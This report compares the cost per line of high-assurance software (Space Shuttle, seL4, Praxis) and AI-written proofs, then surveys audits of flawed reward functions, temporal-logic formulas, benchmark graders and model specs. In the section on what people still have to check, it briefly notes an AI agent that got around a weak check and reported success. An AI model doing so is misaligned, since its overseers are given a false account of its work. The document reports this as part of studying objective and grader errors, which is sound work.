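High-assurance teams have spent from about $17 to $6,000 per line of code, but much of that range comes from how people calculate the figure. Some figures cover a program's first version and others a year of maintenance. Some include the cost of tools the team had to build first. The divisor can be every line in the program or only the lines that changed, and the figures are in dollars from different decades.

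### The Space Shuttle

NASA expected the Shuttle's software to cost $20 million but spent about $200 million. *Computers in Spaceflight*, a history of NASA's onboard computers, attributes the overrun to the more than 2,000 changes in requirements before the first flight. If the program had 248,000 to 400,000 lines by the first flight, it cost about $500 to $800 per line. Some of the money went toward shrinking the code rather than making it correct, because the first ascent program needed 140,000 words of memory and the computers had about 106,000. In the mid-1970s, IBM had as many people writing software for the development laboratory as writing the flight software.

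The software remained expensive after it was flying. In 1993, the National Research Council put the whole process of development and assurance at about $100 million a year. The cost per line depends on which lines share that sum:

| Lines counted | Number | Dollars per line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| All flight and ground software | 1,820,000 | 55 |
| All flight software | 420,000 | 240 |
| Flight software changed in a year, at the average for releases after 1988 | 44,840 | 2,200 |
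| Flight software changed in a year, at the average for 1983 to 1991 | 16,800 | 6,000 |

The third row assumes one release a year, and the fourth spreads the 14 releases of 1983 to 1991 over nine years. The $240 is a yearly maintenance charge, so ten years of maintenance would add $2,400 to the cost of each line. The figures for changed lines are a better guide to the cost of revising such a program, but they overstate the cost of writing the new lines because the same money also paid for retesting old code and maintaining the ground software.

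In 1996, the National Research Council counted about 275 people who supported the software. The $100 million budget comes to $364,000 per person, so it probably also covered other staff and equipment. If each person worked 220 days a year, the team changed only 0.3 to 0.7 lines of flight software per person per working day.

The outside checks that NASA had wanted to end cost $3.2 million a year. If spending was constant from 1988 to mid-1999, each of the 773 issues the checkers recorded in that period cost about $48,000 to find. Dividing the same total by only the 22 issues in the two most severe categories gives about $1.7 million each.

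### Why the accounts of seL4 differ

Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the fullest account of the effort behind seL4:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proofs about seL4 itself | 11 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Total | 22.7 |

One estimate of the total cost is $362 per line. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives about $700 per line for 25 person-years, which include exploratory work the team later dropped, and less than $350 per line for the 12 person-years spent verifying the kernel itself.

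The gap between $362 and $700 per line comes mainly from the cost of labour, since the effort figures, 22.7 and 25 person-years, differ by only 10%. With 8,700 lines of C, the first figure implies about $139,000 per person-year and the second about $244,000. Different overheads, or a mixture of US and Australian dollars, could account for this.

Heiser, one of seL4's developers, cites the 2014 paper in the microkerneldude post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) for a cost of less than $400 per line, and says that this excludes the one-off investment in tools. But the paper's figure of $362 includes the tools. Without them, it would be about $218.

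Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, claim that formally verified systems cost $200 to $400 per line. However, they quote $362 for seL4's correctness and another $78 for its security proofs, a total of $440. Several of them worked for General Dynamics, which was building products on this technology, and the others came from the seL4 research group.

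All these accounts compare seL4 with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme with seven levels of security assurance. On microkerneldude, Heiser mentions an estimate of that size by Green Hills, which makes a competing microkernel, for its own product, but one vendor's estimate is weak evidence about a whole industry. Heiser (2021) says in *Verification and seL4* that the $1,000 also covers evaluation and certification, which the seL4 figures exclude. Klein admits that the comparison is "not entirely fair", though he argues that proving full correctness is at least as hard as proving a particular security property. The team's 2009 paper misprinted the rule as $10,000 per line, an error that Klein and colleagues correct in a footnote.

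The costs of repeating the work are forecasts, ranging from $127 per line in the 2014 paper to about $230 in Klein's. Trustworthy Systems expects a repeat to take less than 10 person-years. Klein's estimate assumes that the same team would do the work with its existing tools and experience.

### Size, completeness and changes

A price per line for a small program can't safely be applied to a large one. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* examined 15,018 separate results from seL4 and a public archive, and reports that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement. Staples and Jeffery (2014) found that effort rose in proportion to the length of the proof in nine related projects. If both relationships hold for whole systems, doubling the size of a specification quadruples the work. Dividing a program into independent modules would reduce the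 effort, but Heiser doubts that anyone could divide seL4 this way.

The work needed for a proof also depends on how complete the specification is. In microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser uses a sorting function as an example. If the specification requires only that the output be in order and have the same length as the input, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. A complete specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The same code could meet both specifications, but proving that it meets the complete one takes more work. Heiser therefore objects to comparing projects by their lines of proof per line of code.

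Changes also take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues report that small optimisations took about a day to write and another two or three to verify. After the developers redesigned the scheduler, the part of the kernel that chooses which thread to run, proving the new version correct took nine person-months. A price based on the first version leaves this work out, and the Shuttle's price per line of the whole program similarly doesn't show the cost of each change.

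### The projects on a common footing

Chapman gives Praxis's productivity in lines per day, so the table assumes 220 working days a year to convert it to person-years of effort. Multiplying each project's effort by $139,000 per person-year, the rate implied by the 2014 seL4 paper, gives a rough common price. The Praxis prices are conversions and do not show what customers paid.

| Project and period | Lines per person-day | Dollars per line | Work included |
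|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, changed lines, early 1990s | 0.3–0.7 | 2,200–6,000 | Development, testing and maintenance |
| seL4, to 2009 | 1.7 | 362 | Design, code, proof and tools |
| seL4 without general tools | 2.9 | 218 | Design, code and proof |
| SHOLIS, 1997 | 7 | 90 | Probably the whole project |
| SAWCS, 2001 | 11 | 57 | Not stated |
| CDIS, 1992 | 13 | 49 | Not stated |
| MULTOS CA, 1999 | 28 | 23 | Not stated |
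| Tokeneer, 2003 | 38 | 17 | Not stated |

At the 7 lines a day listed for SHOLIS, its 27,000 lines would take about 17.5 person-years, close to the 19 that King and colleagues report for the project, including testing and management. The Shuttle prices are reported spending in the dollars of the time. Adjusting for inflation from 1993 to 2014 would raise them by nearly two-thirds.

The estimating tool SLOCCount predicted that conventional development of seL4, with no proof, would take four person-years, or about 10 lines a day and $64 per line at the same labour rate. Four of the five Praxis projects produced more lines per day. This shows that very low reported defect rates don't always require Shuttle-like budgets, but it doesn't show that Praxis's method saved money, because language, application and counting rules differ between the projects.

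### Whether fewer defects can cost less

Amey (2002), in *Correctness By Construction*, argues that higher quality can be cheaper because testing accounts for so much of the cost of critical software. Integration and validation usually take more than half of a project's time, and sometimes 80%. Errors that engineers catch while writing the code don't reach that stage.

Amey's example is a function that decides whether to ring an alarm in a cockpit. It should ring for a "warning" or a "caution" and stay silent for an "advisory". The programmer forgot the "caution" case, so the function returned whatever value happened to be in memory. Most such values counted as "true", which was the right answer, so the tests nearly always passed. Amey based the example on an error in Lockheed's C130J transport aircraft that a week of normal testing had failed to locate. After engineers converted the code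 to SPARK, the analyser located the error in 20 minutes.

Lockheed claimed that the formal testing of its mission software cost less than a fifth of the industry norm, and that productivity was four times that of earlier comparable programmes. Cheaper testing alone can't explain the claimed rise in productivity. Even if testing had made up 80% of the original cost, cutting it to a fifth would leave the total at 36% of what it had been, whereas a fourfold rise in productivity implies 25%. Lockheed also used templates for repetitive code, which may account for some of the saving.

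Amey worked for Praxis and was a principal author of its analysis tool, so he had an interest in the result. He cites an independent review for the UK Ministry of Defence, in which SPARK code had a tenth of the residual errors of ordinary Ada. This supports the claim about quality, although different subcontractors wrote different parts of the aircraft's software. The review doesn't confirm the savings. It also found no significant difference in errors between code certified to the highest aviation level and code at the next level down, which suggests that the extra testing required at the top level achieved little.

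Chapman makes a similar claim for Praxis and challenges customers to demand fewer than 0.1 defects per KLOC for less than $100 per line. Every Praxis price in the table is below $100 per line, but at Klein's higher labour rate, SHOLIS would cost about $158 per line and SAWCS just over $100. Replacing some late testing with early analysis could save money, as Hall also argues. The best direct evidence comes from SHOLIS, where proof of the specification found faults about ten times as fast as unit testing.

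These projects are not a fair sample of software development. Praxis's engineers were experts in their own method, and the company chose which results to present. Its fastest project, Tokeneer, was also its smallest, and Tokeneer's productivity figure leaves out the later work to find and repair five defects. Unstable requirements can also outweigh any saving, as the Shuttle's tenfold overrun shows. None of these studies ran a convincing test, which would give several ordinary teams the same requirements, assign the methods at random, and count costs through years of use.

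There is weaker evidence that complete proof is cheaper. On his blog, microkerneldude, Heiser says that Pistachio, an earlier unverified microkernel built under similar conditions, cost between a third and half as much as seL4. The effort figures are consistent with this, at 6 person-years for Pistachio and 13.7 for seL4, excluding work on its general tools. Heiser says Pistachio's total leaves out later bug-hunting, but that work would have to take nearly 8 person-years to close the gap, and he gives no figure for it.

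In 2016, Heiser predicted that verified software would cost no more than ordinary software within a few years. His evidence was a new language, Cogent, which automatically produces C code and a proof that the translation is correct. Verifying two functions of a file system took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. But the two functions totaled only 500 lines, and Heiser warned that effort grows roughly with the square of size. By 2025, he did not expect anyone to verify a system like seL4 at a significantly lower cost anytime soon.

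### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems have since made writing proofs much less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The project took 102 days, including developing its proof framework, and found 11 bugs in the kernel.

If both researchers worked full-time on every one of those days, they spent 204 person-days, or one for every 33 lines. seL4's specifications, proofs and tools took about 4,500 person-days, 22 times as many. At the labour rate used above, the researchers' time would cost about $19 per line, excluding the AI system and computers. This estimate is rough because they do not report their hours in this form and they used proof tools and a processor model that other people had built.

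The xv6 proof also covers several processor cores, start-up code, assembly code and the compiled program, all of which seL4's original proof left out. The main xv6 theorem describes what appears on the console when a user types certain commands, but it does not show that the system always makes progress or that one program cannot learn another's secrets. The result is still strong evidence against Heiser's 2025 forecast, though xv6 is not a high-performance microkernel like seL4.

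The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. For seL4, people wrote about 165,000 lines of proof by hand in 11 person-years. At that speed, 1.6 million lines would take one person more than a century. Proof length is therefore no longer a useful measure of human effort.

Smaller programs can cost very little to verify. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), three agents running Claude Opus 5.5 worked for about 35 hours on a benchmark of 1,007 programs. The run cost $1,792, or about $1.80 per program. In *Djinnlang* (2026), an agent using Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and $1,026 to write, prove and optimise three programs, including $666 for optimisation. Another agent, using GPT-6 Astra, worked from the same specifications and took 33 minutes and an estimated $47. Because the two costs differ about twentyfold, a single price is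 a poor guide to the cost of AI-assisted proof in general.

Costs per attempt can also mislead, because many attempts fail. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports about $8 per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 46% of the tasks, so each success cost about $17. A small model trained for the purpose solved 49% with several rounds of debugging, at $0.61 per task or about $1.24 per success, not counting its training. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude's median cost per proof attempt was $1.17, but attempts that timed out after an hour cost about $11 each.

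Subscriptions can hide most of the expense. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a 10,445-line mathematical proof for which the mathematician paid $200. The same usage would have cost about $6,300 at the standard price per token.

### What people still have to check

A proof checker can reject a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not inspect their own proof. They still had to plan it, help design its intermediate specifications and decide what the final theorem should say. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They must also trust the proof checker and their model of the hardware.

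Mistakes in the specification can survive proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK. One encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and a routine for deriving encryption keys passed every check despite a transposition error. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

Translation into the prover's language also needs checking. The VeriContest team adapted the code or specification of 27 programs to make the translation work. They found no disagreement between translated programs and the originals on 19,555 test cases, but those tests covered only 105 of the 1,007 programs. *EconCSLib* (2026) reports 986,391 lines of formal proof for 24 economics and computation papers, but people had not yet finished confirming that the formal statements match the papers, a step the project calls "expensive".

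AI tools can partly automate the writing of specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports that one such tool took an average of 28 minutes per program to write specifications and try to verify the code against them, compared with five months of manual work on one program that reads security certificates. The comparison shows a large saving in effort, but it does not show that the automatic specifications express what users need.

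Even if proofs and proof tools had cost nothing, seL4 would have needed 2.7 person-years for its design, code and specifications, or about $43 per line. That figure may be too low for a specification of the same quality, because the proof work exposed many of the errors in the seL4 and SHOLIS specifications. If an AI system does the proof work, people may have to spend some of the savings on reviewing the specification separately.

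## Audits and experiments on hand-written AI objectives

Training an AI system to meet an objective is only as good as the objective, just as a proof is only as good as its specification. Researchers have looked for errors in reward functions, logical formulas, graders and written rules of behaviour. In most of the samples where they could count errors, at least a quarter of the items had one.

These results are shares of faulty reward functions, formulas or tasks rather than defects per KLOC, which is a poor measure for very short texts. But a share counts an item with five errors only once. If errors fall at random among items of similar length, a share f of faulty items implies an average of −ln(1 − f) errors per item, which is 0.36 for a share of 30% and 0.69 for 50%. Each count also depends partly on judgement, because people have to decide what an objective's writer meant before they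 can call it wrong.

### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning, the kind of training that adjusts a system to collect more reward. The 19 included every paper on self-driving that they had found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For 10 of them, picked arbitrarily, they tried to reconstruct the whole training problem. Only one of the 10 papers described it thoroughly, so they wrote to the authors of the others for the missing details. They then applied eight checks:

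| Problem that the check looks for | Papers or reward functions with the problem |
|---|---|
| Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 |
| Ranking of two drives that contradicts human consensus | 7 of 9 |
| Tolerance of more risk than people accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loophole that appears in training | One mild case |
| Missing outcome | No count |
| Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
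| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of 8 whose authors explained their process |
| Incomplete description in the paper | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a fault and failing any of the others as a warning. The second and third checks cover nine reward functions because collisions were impossible in the tenth paper's task.

Rewarding a way of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, is called reward shaping. Designers use it to speed up learning, and some known methods guarantee that it won't change which behaviour earns the most reward. None of the eight closely examined papers with shaping discussed such a guarantee. One of them, about a racing game, reported that its cars took poor lines around the track because the reward kept them in the centre.

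The paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, has a reward function that fails the second check. At each step the car receives

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δ means the change since the last step, d is the distance covered towards the goal in metres, v is the speed in km/h, and c is the collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms, s and o, are the shares of the car that are on the sidewalk and in the wrong lane. Knox and colleagues compared three outcomes of a one-kilometre trip, assuming a speed of 60 km/h and a crash that destroys the car in the wrong lane:

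| Term | Stays parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Speed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Collision damage | 0 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| Sidewalk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong lane | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **501** | **1,003** |

Crashing the car scores 501 more than leaving it parked. The penalty for destroying the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The result does not depend on the exact damage scale, because damage would have to reach about 25 million units before the crash scored below zero.

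A larger penalty can easily correct the ranking of outcomes, but correcting the car's tolerance of risk takes a much larger increase. With a penalty of 1,000 for total damage, the car would stay parked rather than drive to a certain crash. But it would still drive if it completed only one trip for every two crashes, because the 1,003 it gains from the successful trip slightly exceeds the 998 it loses from the two crashes (499 each). The penalty would have to be about 100 million for the car to stay parked unless it could drive about 100,000 km between crashes.

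Knox and colleagues did a similar calculation for the two reward functions that ranked parking above crashing. A crash every 1.02 km was acceptable under one, and a crash every 0.11 km under the other. Even under the stricter function, a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States and still be acceptable.

Their own appendix mistakenly gives −515.71 as the total for a crash under the more cautious function. That is the value for a car that hits something at zero speed; at the speed they assumed, the total is about −2,342. The published figure of 1.02 km matches the correct total, so the mistake did not affect their conclusion.

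These were research projects in simulators, not products, and one of the seven functions that preferred a crash was for the racing game, so the count without it is six of eight. All nine functions give the highest total for arriving safely, so a car that could drive perfectly would have no reason to crash. The fault matters when safe arrival is uncertain, for example in heavy snow, when a person might decide not to drive at all.

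Some designers might also defend a low crash penalty as necessary for learning, because a car penalized too heavily for early crashes may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting from a better driver or gradually raising the penalty to its proper value. Their reply is convincing for a reward function meant to define good driving, though the designer still has to find the proper value.

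### Experts designing rewards for a small task

The driving papers show what designers published, but readers have to infer what the designers intended. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) removed most of that uncertainty in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by giving 30 experts the same task with a known true score.

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the last step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

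A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The experts chose the numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and tried to train the best agent they could. Of the 30 experts, 16 (53%) wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that the behaviour it rewarded most was not the behaviour that earned the highest true score. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 70%.

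Booth and colleagues found that experts tended to rate how good each situation was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. A hypothetical example shows how sensible ratings can go wrong. Suppose a designer gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being fed. Food and water are six moves apart, and thirst comes after ten steps on average:

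- **Eating until thirsty, then walking to the water and back:** 10 − 6 + 3 = 7 over 22 steps, or about 0.32 per step.
- **Staying at the water and drinking:** 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 per step.

The agent at the water earns more and never eats. The real difference is larger than in this simple calculation, because an agent walking back to the food would often become thirsty again on the way.

The experiment also tested whether a reward function that works with one learning algorithm works with others. Booth and colleagues took 5,196 versions of the four numbers and used them to train agents under different settings, such as how quickly the agent learned and how much weight it gave to later rewards. The rankings of the reward functions under different settings were largely uncorrelated. Among the experts, 68% had overfitted their reward function, so that it suited their own choice of algorithm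 or settings better than others. (This can't be a share of all 30, since no whole number of 30 people is 68%.)

A designer who trains an agent, dislikes the result and adjusts the reward is therefore testing the reward function under only one set of conditions, like a software team that tests a program on one machine before releasing it for all. Trial and error is also the usual method. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had used it for their most recent reward function.

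Better methods are at an early stage. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards apart from the eight manual checks, and considers it impractical to search by hand for every unintended incentive in a domain as complex as driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, but warns that it may mislead designers if people's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.

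### Writing temporal-logic formulas

Some designers use logical formulas instead of rewards. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes how a system may behave over a sequence of steps. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x is true at every step from now on |
| F(x) | x is true at some step, now or later |
| X(x) | x is true at the next step |
| x U y | y becomes true at some point, and x is true until then |

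A rule that the cleaning robot must stop whenever it hits furniture could be written G(hit → X(stop)). Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step. A robot that hits nothing on that step could ignore every later collision and still satisfy the formula.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which people translated short English statements into linear temporal logic (LTL). The 29 researchers who took part had all used or studied LTL before, and they got 28% of their 58 answers wrong. Students on a logic course got 47% wrong. The most common mistake was leaving out a G, the operator that means "always". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made an error while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed.

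These errors are in formulas that would fit on one line, and a real specification may need dozens of such formulas. If each formula had an independent 28% chance of being wrong, a set of ten would be entirely correct only about 4% of the time. But the study probably makes the task look harder than it is, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many misconceptions in an earlier round and asked participants not to use tools that could check what their formulas meant. An engineer with such a tool would catch some of the mistakes.

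The English statements were also open to interpretation. "Blue will turn on" could mean that a blue light is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on. Greenman and colleagues labelled 18 student answers from one year as correct under a reasonable reading that the researchers had not intended. Accepting those answers would lower that year's error rate from 47% to about 41%. But some correct answers included unnecessary terms that suggested the writer had misunderstood an operator, so the error rate doesn't capture some confusion.

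### Judging what a formula permits

A reviewer has to work out whether a formula permits any behaviour that the designer would not want, which is harder than translating it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* using signal temporal logic, a related notation that can also refer to measured quantities and time intervals. They showed 62 people the starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a formula that restricted the blue team's movements. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the formula wins, at least one such plan loses, or no such plan exists.

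On average, participants judged 45% of the formulas correctly. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the formulas were valid, so someone who approved every formula without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve formulas, and their errors were mostly in the dangerous direction. When a formula allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone reviewing the cleaning robot's reward function could make the same mistake, because it is much easier to picture the robot cleaning a floor than emptying its bin to collect the dirt again.

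Each participant saw some formulas as symbols, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to how well they did. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but there were only 13 of them, and they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Siu and colleagues do not claim that working engineers would do this badly. Most participants had no training in formal methods, the game was new to all of them, and a wrong answer cost them less than a dollar. But the formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols and the opposing players never moved, so many real specifications would be harder. Experience reduces the difficulty, but the SHOLIS engineers were experts who reviewed their specification formally, and proof still exposed about 50 faults that those reviews had missed.

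There is little evidence that people can interpret temporal logic formulas. Siu and colleagues searched for papers that presented temporal logic as interpretable or transparent and found 25. None had tested the claim by asking people outside the research team to interpret the formulas.

### Tests that grade code

The largest audits of AI objectives concern graders. Each of the 500 programming tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives an AI model a bug report or feature request from an open-source project and the code from before the change. The model edits the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and filtering out those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

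OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
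| Tests check for functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model could solve the problem correctly and still fail because it chose another name. Another task came from a change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

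The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks audited, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct answers make models fail, so they will be overrepresented in a sample of failures. If all the other 362 tasks were sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16%. The true rate is probably higher, because the audit did not cover the tasks that o3 passed consistently, where tests that accept wrong answers would tend to be.

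Even 16% is high for tasks that had already had three independent expert reviews. Shah and colleagues' survey of delivered software found a median of 4.3 defects per KLOC. At that rate, a 40-line test file would have about a 16% chance of containing a defect. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since many of the flaws in the tasks are mismatches between a test and a description rather than mistakes in the test code. But the comparison suggests that a grader can be about as reliable as ordinary delivered software and still be wrong for one task in six.

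OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. This is a better guide to the whole benchmark than the 59.4%, though neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

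*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This lower figure may be consistent with OpenAI's two counts, which also include solvable tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. Without the tasks for which this was the main problem, OpenAI's counts would fall to about 23% and 25%. The rough agreement is reassuring because OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models' failures come from bad tests.

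Models also pass some broken tasks. Frontier models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so models must have passed at least 10% of the tasks despite their flaws. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or solutions seen in training. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

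What counts as an error in the grader depends partly on definition. In its February audit, OpenAI called a test "wide" if it checked something that the description left out. By July, the company had renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which moves the fault from the test to the description, although changing either would repair the task. The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed most over weak tests, which the engineers gave as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

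### Answer keys in mathematics

An answer key is a simpler grader than a test suite, but it can still be wrong. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. A program compares each model's answers with the answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's list of changes, the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 out of the original 350.

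Errors were about as common in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems, or 38%) as in the easier tiers (128 of 300, or 43%).

Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath were much lower than the figure it reported in 2026. Second reviews of a random sample found errors that needed correction in about one problem in 20. Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed a conservative error rate of 10%, when the organisation knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems.

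The sample for the second reviews was random, so selection does not explain the low estimate. If 42% of those problems had errors, reviewers who reported errors in 5% had a removal efficiency of about 12%, compared with the 85% that Capers Jones gives for formal code inspections. The 12% may be too low, because the June update could include small corrections that the earlier reviewers would not have counted, and the set of problems may have changed in the meantime. But even the share with fatal errors is more than six times the earlier estimate.

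In both FrontierMath and Firefox, a new method of searching found many errors that experts had missed. An error rate from a single round of expert review is therefore better read as a minimum, particularly when each item takes a specialist hours or days to solve.

### Written specifications of behaviour

Some AI developers publish a model spec, a document describing in ordinary language how their models should behave. Researchers have no answer key to check a spec against, so *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses disagreement between models to look for errors. The study generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must favor one value over another, and compared the responses of 12 leading models.

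Suppose the cleaning robot's written rules require it to clean up spills immediately and forbid it to make noise while anyone is asleep. Someone spills a drink at night. If half of a group of these robots clean it up and the other half wait until morning, the rules probably need an order of priority. If all of them wait, the rules may be clear enough.

The scenarios with high disagreement had 5 to 13 times as many violations of the specification as the others. They also exposed principles in the documents that contradict each other, wording that allows several interpretations, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a good response from a mediocre one.

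The study reports large numbers but does not give an error rate for the specifications. A scenario in which models disagree is more like a failure than a defect, since one ambiguous clause could cause disagreement in thousands of scenarios. To calculate an error rate, someone would have to trace each disagreement to a clause, decide whether the clause was at fault, and divide the number of faulty clauses by the total number of clauses. The study also covered only the parts of the specifications about a model's character, not those on safety or capabilities.

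Models can disagree for reasons other than a flawed document. The study found consistent differences in values between families of models, which may come from how each developer trained them, so two models could respond differently even to a clear rule. Similarly, a high rate of violations can mean that the rule is hard to interpret or that the models have not learned to follow it.

Models may also agree when the specification is flawed. Models trained on similar text may all misread a clause the same way, just as the separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs. They may also all correctly follow a clause that is itself a mistake. Comparing the models' answers would reveal neither problem, so the method is most useful for choosing which clauses people should examine first.

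## Whether the same rigour could be applied to AI objectives

Few of the reward functions, formulas and graders in these audits had been checked as thoroughly as the Shuttle software or seL4. Many of them are short, so a developer could check one that thoroughly. It is less clear that the result would be as reliable, because the low defect rates come from code that carries out a goal, whereas these texts define one.

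### The case for intensive checking

Suppose a reward function or grader has 200 lines. If defects occur independently and at a constant density, the chance that it has at least one is

1 − e^(−density × size)

At 4.3 defects per thousand lines of code, the median in Shah and colleagues' survey, a 200-line program would have 0.86 defects on average and a 58% chance of at least one. At 0.04 per thousand lines, Praxis's figure for MULTOS CA, the chance of at least one would be 0.8%.

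Checking 200 lines would cost $80,000 at $400 per line, the ceiling that Heiser gives for seL4 on microkerneldude, and $200,000 at $1,000 per line, the rule of thumb for conventional security certification. Reducing the chance of a defect from 58% to 0.8% is worth $80,000 if a defect would cost the developer more than about $140,000, and worth $200,000 if it would cost more than about $350,000. A faulty objective that ruined a training run worth millions of dollars would cost far more than either amount. AI-written proofs could make checking much cheaper. At the xv6 project's rate of $19 per line for researchers' time, 200 lines would cost $3,800, plus the cost of the AI system and computers.

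The high error rates in published graders are weak evidence against this argument, because people have rarely spent so much on one grader. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough repair of the coding benchmark that OpenAI had criticised. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that two AI-assisted audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. By comparison, $80,000 would pay for one engineer for 127 working days at the labour rate used earlier for seL4.

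The calculation assumes that defects are independent and that rates for code carry over to objectives. In practice, defects cluster, as they did in Ericsson's telephone exchanges. At the same average density, clustering would leave more objectives free of defects and give the faulty ones more defects each. As for the second assumption, the 0.04 per KLOC comes from a system of 100,000 lines with about four known defects, and short programs can have much higher densities. At the 33.2 per KLOC that Shah found in the shortest open-source modules, a 200-line objective would almost certainly have a defect.

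The price of $80,000, for 200 lines at $400 per line, also covers only one objective, while a training run may use thousands of tasks with separate tests. Checking 10,000 graders of that length would cost $800 million. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an article by Mechanize, which sells such tasks, argues that AI developers should not spend much less than $500 per task and predicts that the figure will reach a few thousand dollars within a year. Mechanize has an interest in high prices, but even its forecast is far below $80,000.

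### An objective is its own specification

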